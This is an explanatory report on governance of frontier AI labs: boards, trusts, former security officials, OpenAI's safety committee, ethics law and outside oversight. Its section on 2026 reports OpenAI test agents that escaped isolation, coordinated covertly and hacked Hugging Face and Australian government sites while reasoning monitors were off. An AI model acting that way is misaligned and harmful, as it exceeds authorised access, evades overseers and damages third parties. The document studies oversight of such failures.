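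Anthropic's trustees are a step further from its daily decisions. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing portion of the board, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* said in 2023 that that portion would become a majority within four years. They also get notice of actions that could significantly change the company, and they have no financial stake in it.

However, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic wanted a way to correct an experimental structure, but this provision also makes the trustees' power depend partly on investors leaving it in place. A trustee who disliked a Pentagon contract could try to persuade the board or help replace some of its members, but could not cancel the contract.

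Cohen has less formal power than any trustee. He sits on Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, which the company created in 2025. Anthropic also named Fontaine to the council, along with Roy Blunt, a former senator who served on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Fontaine can help choose directors as a trustee, but his council seat gives him no additional say in that choice.

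An employee may affect a lab's government work more than a director who attends occasional meetings. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior aide to the secretary of the Army, joined OpenAI in 2024 and came to lead its national security partnerships. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council before becoming Anthropic's head of national security policy in 2025. People in such jobs know how agencies buy technology and whom to contact there. They can shape the details of an agreement before any director sees it, but their managers can overrule them.

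Powell McCormick gave up a director's vote when she left Meta's board, but she gained day-to-day authority over one of the company's largest projects.

### A pattern or a few prominent cases?

OpenAI had nine directors at the end of 2024. It had listed seven that March, and Nakasone and Kolter joined during the summer. McKay reports in *Adebayo Ogunlesi Joins OpenAI’s Board of Directors* that an appointment in January 2025 brought the total to ten. At the end of 2024, Anthropic had four directors and Meta had ten, not counting the three that Meta (2025) announced in January.

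Of these 23 people, only Nakasone (about 4%) had held a senior post in an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A broader definition would raise the count to two (about 9%) by adding Robert Kimmitt, Meta's lead independent director. He had been executive secretary of the National Security Council in the 1980s and reached the rank of major general in the Army Reserve, according to The Org's *Robert M. Kimmitt*. Larry Summers of OpenAI, a former Treasury secretary, would count only if the definition covered almost any senior government official.

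Google DeepMind is harder to compare because it belongs to Alphabet, which is a much larger business. None of Alphabet's directors came from an intelligence agency or the Pentagon. Including Amazon would raise the total, since its board had both Alexander and Jamie Gorelick, who was the Pentagon's top lawyer in the 1990s.

Anthropic also had three trustees at the end of 2024, none with a background in intelligence or defence. Former security officials had not taken over the labs' boards by then, although a few well-known appointments made the trend look larger than it was.

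The count is much weaker evidence about staff, because labs don't publish full lists of their employees and former posts. Once labs began seeking government work in 2024, they had good reason to hire people who understood the agencies. The growth in 2025 was real but did not extend to every appointment. According to Anthropic, its next trustee after Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, came from law and public policy.

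### Are there comparable ties at Chinese labs?

There is no well-known case of a retired Chinese intelligence or military officer joining the board of a lab such as DeepSeek or Zhipu. This is weak evidence that such people are absent, because Chinese labs disclose less about their staff and an intelligence officer's career may be secret.

The Chinese state can also put a serving official on a company's board, which is a more direct connection than a retired official provides. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and filled one of its three board seats with a government official. Jeffrey Ding had described this kind of arrangement, a "special management share", in 2018. The subsidiary held licences for ByteDance's Chinese apps, so the seat does not show that the official directed ByteDance's AI research.

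Nakasone was a private citizen when he joined OpenAI's board, and as a director he owed his duties to OpenAI, not the NSA. An official who represents the state on a Chinese company's board has a much clearer obligation to follow government instructions.

### From the companies into government

People also moved from industry into government roles, sometimes without leaving the industry. Eric Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technology advisers to the Pentagon, from 2016 to 2020, and the NSCAI until 2021. When Google employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, he was both advising the Pentagon and sitting on the board of Google's parent company. As chair, he could not award contracts, but he could help decide what officials heard about AI.

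In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. They advise the Army part-time and could keep their company jobs, so Bosworth, Weil and Sankar were serving in the Army while working for companies that might sell to it.

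Paul Christiano is an AI researcher, not a former intelligence or defence official, but he has moved between AI companies and government more than any of them. He led research at OpenAI on making AI follow human intentions, left in 2021, and became one of Anthropic's first trustees. In April 2024 he resigned from the trust to become head of AI safety at AISI, which tested both companies' models later that year. He also served as a senior adviser to CAISI. In September 2026 OpenAI appointed him to the boards of the company and its non-profit, with a seat on the safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

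## Do such appointments strengthen or weaken oversight?

That depends on the kind of oversight. A board oversees a company on behalf of the company or its mission, with access to confidential information. A government oversees companies on behalf of the public. It can pass laws, demand documents and punish offenders, and voters can remove the politicians in charge. A director who persuades a lab to fix a security flaw makes the public safer, but the public can't question her about any flaws she let pass.

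Better oversight by a board could weaken government oversight if officials assume that a respected former colleague has things under control and look less closely themselves. OpenAI is the best case for examining this because it gave a board committee formal power over releases, and Paul Nakasone joined that committee within weeks of its creation.

### What can OpenAI's safety committee do?

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 and told it to review the company's safeguards within 90 days. Four directors, including Sam Altman, led the committee, and its other members were five of the company's technical and policy experts, including its heads of security and safety systems (OpenAI, 2024). The committee was therefore partly reviewing its members' own work, and it could only make recommendations.

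In September 2024 Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter became chair. The other members were Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns. Fortune (2024) reported this as the committee's own power, but OpenAI's wording left some doubt about what the four members could do if the other directors disagreed.

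The restructuring of October 2025 removed most of that doubt. OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which the original non-profit still controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for a list of conditions. These are the ones that affected the committee:

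| | From September 2024 | After the restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| Place in OpenAI | Committee of the non-profit's board | Still a committee of the non-profit's board, not the company's |
| Power over releases | Delay a release, "along with the full board" | Require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow it |
| Legal basis | A written decision of the board | The same decision, plus a contract with the company and promises to two states |
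| Chair | A director of the non-profit | The same, but barred from the company's board; may attend its meetings and see its papers |

In their signed agreement, OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) state that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. OpenAI therefore presented this as an existing power that the restructuring protected. The company also can't remove it without California knowing, because the non-profit must tell the state in advance about any material change.

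Another condition, which may matter as much, is that the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety or security. A director who delayed a profitable model on safety grounds could therefore cite this rule to investors who objected.

These conditions connect the two kinds of oversight. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general can meet senior company staff every quarter and take a dispute over the agreement to a court in San Francisco. Elected officials can therefore check whether OpenAI has preserved the committee's powers, but they don't sit on the committee or see what it decides.

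It is hard to tell how much power the committee has in practice. The contract between the non-profit and the company gives it an "effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what "safety and security" covers. The campaign also found no public sign that the non-profit has staff to help the committee, whose members are all part-time. The company must supply the people and resources the non-profit reasonably needs, so the committee could presumably ask for some.

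When the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. In an interview published by Fortune (2025) the following week, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release.

He testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had held up a model on many other occasions. He said nobody at the company had resisted. This is evidence against Weissman's charge, though he didn't say which models were involved, how long they waited or what was wrong with them. The public learned this only because Musk had sued.

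### How did the committee do in 2026?

The hardest test of oversight came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack. They stole credentials and copied private code.

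OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents began communicating through an improvised message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after a repair |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked |
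| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |

The June decision is the most troubling. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff had already traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board to move through the network. OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

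OpenAI (2026) later said that the committee would oversee its review of the incident. What the committee knew before the attack is not public. A power to delay releases would have helped little, since the damage happened during internal testing and nobody was about to release the main model involved. To prevent the damage, the committee would have needed to hear about the alarm in June and have the authority to stop a test. Its right to require safety measures may include that authority, but OpenAI has not said so.

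Part-time directors can't reasonably be expected to supervise an on-call engineer, but they could have set a rule in advance, for example that a test must stop as soon as isolated agents are found communicating. A former NSA director seems well qualified to suggest such a rule.

Much less is known about the committee's part in two later decisions. OpenAI's agents had also accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, and in late September the company apologised for responding badly. Axadle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* quotes the company as saying that it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account after its investigation, but acknowledging that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner". It is not known whether any director saw the case before the apology.

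The same week, OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had not been good enough at staying within its authorised scope or telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons, but it doesn't show whether the committee had any influence, because the company credited its own standards and CBS reported no role for the directors. The directors may have insisted on the delay or only been told about it.

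The clearest criticism of the committee concerns OpenAI's framework for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, which OpenAI said in 2024 the committee would approve. The current version, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025 and promises a review at least once a year. It contains no safeguards for models that reach the "Critical" level of danger, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model got there. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and Not For Private Gain found that the company still had not updated the framework. OpenAI had promised an update two weeks earlier and had taken extra precautions with Astra, but the committee did not need secret information to notice that the framework lacked safeguards for the Critical level.

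Paul Christiano, who has stronger technical knowledge, joined the committee that month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were subjective guesses. He also said that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. That advice is sensible for judging the committee too, because it publishes so little.

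Christiano's appointment may also have helped OpenAI keep a promise to the states. By late October 2026, the non-profit needed one director besides Kolter who did not sit on the company's board. Christiano's statement mentions only the non-profit's board, but Axios reported that he joined both. If he did, he would not count towards the requirement. The two directors appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers.

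Some former staff evidently thought it was worth appealing to the committee. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who then published an open letter to the board, the committee and two advisory groups. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell from the two public statements whether that is true. Even if it is, other employees may become more cautious about what they say, and the committee depends on employees to learn what managers leave out of their briefings.

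### What may a retired general do for an AI company?

American law allows a general to join an AI company the day after retiring. Two statutes restrict her work there, mainly by limiting whom she may contact on the company's behalf.

Section 207 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for former officials to represent someone else before the government in a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, that they worked on personally and substantially while in office. This ban is permanent. A two-year ban covers specific matters that were under their official responsibility during their last year in office, even if they did not work on them. Generals and other senior officials also have a one-year "cooling-off" period, during which they may not ask their former agency to do anything for an employer or client.

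Section 1045 of the defence act for fiscal year 2018 is stricter about lobbying. Three- and four-star officers may not lobby on Defense Department matters for two years after leaving the military, and one- and two-star officers may not for one year. The ban covers contact with senior people, chiefly generals, admirals and political appointees. It also covers preparation for that contact, so a former officer may not write the talking points for a colleague's meeting with one of them.

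Suppose a four-star Army general retired on 1 February 2024, having spent her last year in the Army, and joined an AI company that wanted to sell it software:

| From | What she may now do | What she still may not do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Join the board or staff, advise on security, talk to members of Congress | Ask anyone in the Army to act for the company; lobby senior officials about Pentagon business |
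| February 2025 | Ask an Army colonel or career civil servant to consider the company's product | Lobby senior officials; represent the company in specific matters that were her responsibility in her last year |
| February 2026 | Lobby senior officials, including the defense secretary, for a new contract | Represent the company in any specific matter she worked on personally and substantially |

In March 2024, a hypothetical general who left her posts in the same month as Nakasone could teach the company's engineers how foreign spies get into networks, but she could not call the Army's purchasing office. A year later she could call it if she spoke to somebody junior enough. By March 2026 she could ask the secretary for a meeting. Most of the time limits that applied to Nakasone have therefore probably expired too.

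The lifetime ban restricts retired officers less at AI companies than at traditional arms makers. A general who spent years managing a fighter jet programme can never argue the manufacturer's case on that contract. The frontier labs' largest Pentagon contracts date from 2025, so an officer who retired in early 2024 can't have worked on them, and the ban doesn't stop that officer from arguing a lab's case on them.

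Neither statute limits what she tells the board about other matters. She could tell the directors which agencies have money, which officials dislike the company, and how the Pentagon usually reacts to a refusal. During the first two years she could not prepare a particular approach to a senior official, but it would be hard for an outsider to enforce the distinction between preparation and general advice.

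### Do former officials make the labs safer?

The first argument for these appointments is that they bring expertise, and some evidence supports it. The committee that Nakasone had joined completed its review in September 2024, and OpenAI adopted its recommendations. The company said it was working to further restrict employees' access to information and to add staff to its round-the-clock security teams. These were sensible steps for a lab that had suffered an intrusion the year before, though a good security consultant might have recommended them too.

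The Hugging Face attack counts somewhat against the argument. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the company's own research systems and read hundreds of stored credentials while a former NSA director sat on the committee responsible for security. Nobody can say whether the outcome would have been worse without him, and board members don't run security day to day. But having an expert on the board does not guarantee that the company's staff will handle security competently.

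A company can also get the expertise without giving anyone a vote on its board. When OpenAI founded the committee, it said it would consult former cybersecurity officials, including Rob Joyce, who already advised the company, and John Carlin. An adviser can explain how a foreign agency would attack a data centre just as well as a director can. But managers find it harder to ignore a director, which matters mostly when the advice is expensive to follow.

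Another claim is that a former official gives the company a trusted channel to the security agencies, so warnings travel faster. An NSA analyst who notices an attack on a lab may hesitate to call a stranger, and a lab that finds something alarming may not know whom to tell. This is plausible, but the events of 2026 give it little support. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI told it that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and Australian agencies waited for preliminary findings that OpenAI could have shared sooner. A director's contacts could not have passed on the first warning before OpenAI understood it, and the second delay came from a decision to wait.

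The law may also restrict how a retired general uses her contacts. During the cooling-off year, she might be allowed to tell her old agency about a threat, but asking it to help her company would probably break the rules. By the time she can use her contacts freely, many of them will have left their posts. A lab that wants a dependable channel would do better to formally agree on one with an agency and have its security staff use it.

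Critics fear that such appointments weaken oversight by making officials too deferential to the companies. Officials may trust a former commander's word, or avoid annoying a company that they hope will give them a similar job. A criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job, but it doesn't stop them from being friendly to that company in the years before negotiations start.

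In the public disputes of 2026, officials showed little deference to companies that had made such appointments. Anthropic appointed several former security officials and lawmakers as advisers in 2025, and the Pentagon still excluded its products the next year. OpenAI had Nakasone on its board when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6. These cases show that connections do not protect a company from a determined administration. They are weaker evidence about routine decisions, such as how thoroughly an official questions a test result, because favouritism there would go unreported.

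Christiano joined OpenAI's board after working at the government institute that tested its models, which shows why the worry is still reasonable. Nothing public suggests that he went easy on the company, and his gloomy statement on joining makes it seem unlikely that the seat was a reward for favours. But few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, and most of the jobs for such people are at the labs. If the government banned its testers from ever joining a lab, it would struggle to hire any. A fixed waiting period and a published list of the matters a tester had worked on would interfere less with hiring.

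The most alarming charge is that former officials give intelligence agencies informal access to what people type into chatbots. No public evidence shows that this has happened at OpenAI or any other lab. That is only mildly reassuring, because both sides would want to keep such an arrangement secret. But a director would be poorly placed to help, because he would need employees to extract the data, and any of them could expose him.

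The rules on former officials would do little to stop a government from using a general's influence on a company, because they exist to stop companies from using that influence on the government. Strict limits on how long a lab keeps conversations would do more for users who worry about surveillance, because the government cannot obtain deleted data through a court order or a friendly director.

There is modest evidence that the appointments improve security, and little or no evidence for the other three claims. The appointments probably help boards a little, but they are no substitute for a government's own ability to examine a lab.

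### Who watches the labs from outside?

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. OpenAI already had such a committee, and its experience suggests that the other companies' committees could slow a release but might not hear about an accident in time. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes the accord as a commitment to self-police, which President Trump called "morally binding". A company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

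An outside auditor could find problems that a board misses, provided the auditor has free access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that.

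Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Its researchers handle secrets that rivals would like to have, so some limits are fair. But the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack were the sort of thing an assessor might learn from a worried engineer, who is less likely to speak up if her employer has to be told first.

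On 4 October, Trump announced the government's newest body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group will review how agencies hear about AI break-ins, jailbreaks and other failures. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and how the federal government should respond.

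A review of how agencies are notified addresses a weakness, given how Australia and Hugging Face learned what OpenAI's agents had done. But the Force's job is to coordinate, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. It is not a regulator. It can recommend that companies report accidents within a day, but another agency would need the legal authority to require them to.

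One clear advantage of putting the intelligence director in charge is that he sees secret assessments of what foreign governments and criminals can do with AI. But he has less experience with the technology itself. Clayton was a corporate lawyer and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, before becoming intelligence director in August 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* The agencies he oversees also use the labs' models, so his own analysts could lose a tool if a dispute took a popular model off the market.

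Clayton rejects a pause in developing more advanced models and thinks existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with the harms. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he told CNBC the country had promoted aviation and safety "at the same time" and would do so again. The history of aviation is less encouraging than he implied, because Congress used to require the Federal Aviation Administration to promote air travel as well as make it safe, and in 1996, after a fatal airliner crash, it changed the law to put safety first because the two duties could conflict. Clayton's group has the same two duties and was set up, in Trump's words, to ensure that America "continues to lead the World".

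Congressional committees can demand internal documents, question executives under oath and publish the answers, which neither a board nor a task force will do. An inquiry would be a good way to find out who at OpenAI knew about the June alarm, but it would come after the event, and a committee can't order a company to stop a test.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines for breaking it, which can encourage companies to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement, separate from its existing Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the new one weaker in several places. It omits the older framework's requirement that OpenAI stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level in certain fields. The older framework also commits OpenAI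 to working with outside testers, while the new one says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework applies mainly to models that customers use, so it would have been of limited use against agents that escaped during an internal test.

Not For Private Gain is critical of OpenAI, and a company could have innocent reasons for keeping a legal document short. But if a state fines companies for breaking their own promises, they still have an incentive to make fewer. Legislators could avoid this by writing the most important requirements into law, such as a deadline for reporting an escaped agent, and letting each company's framework cover the rest.
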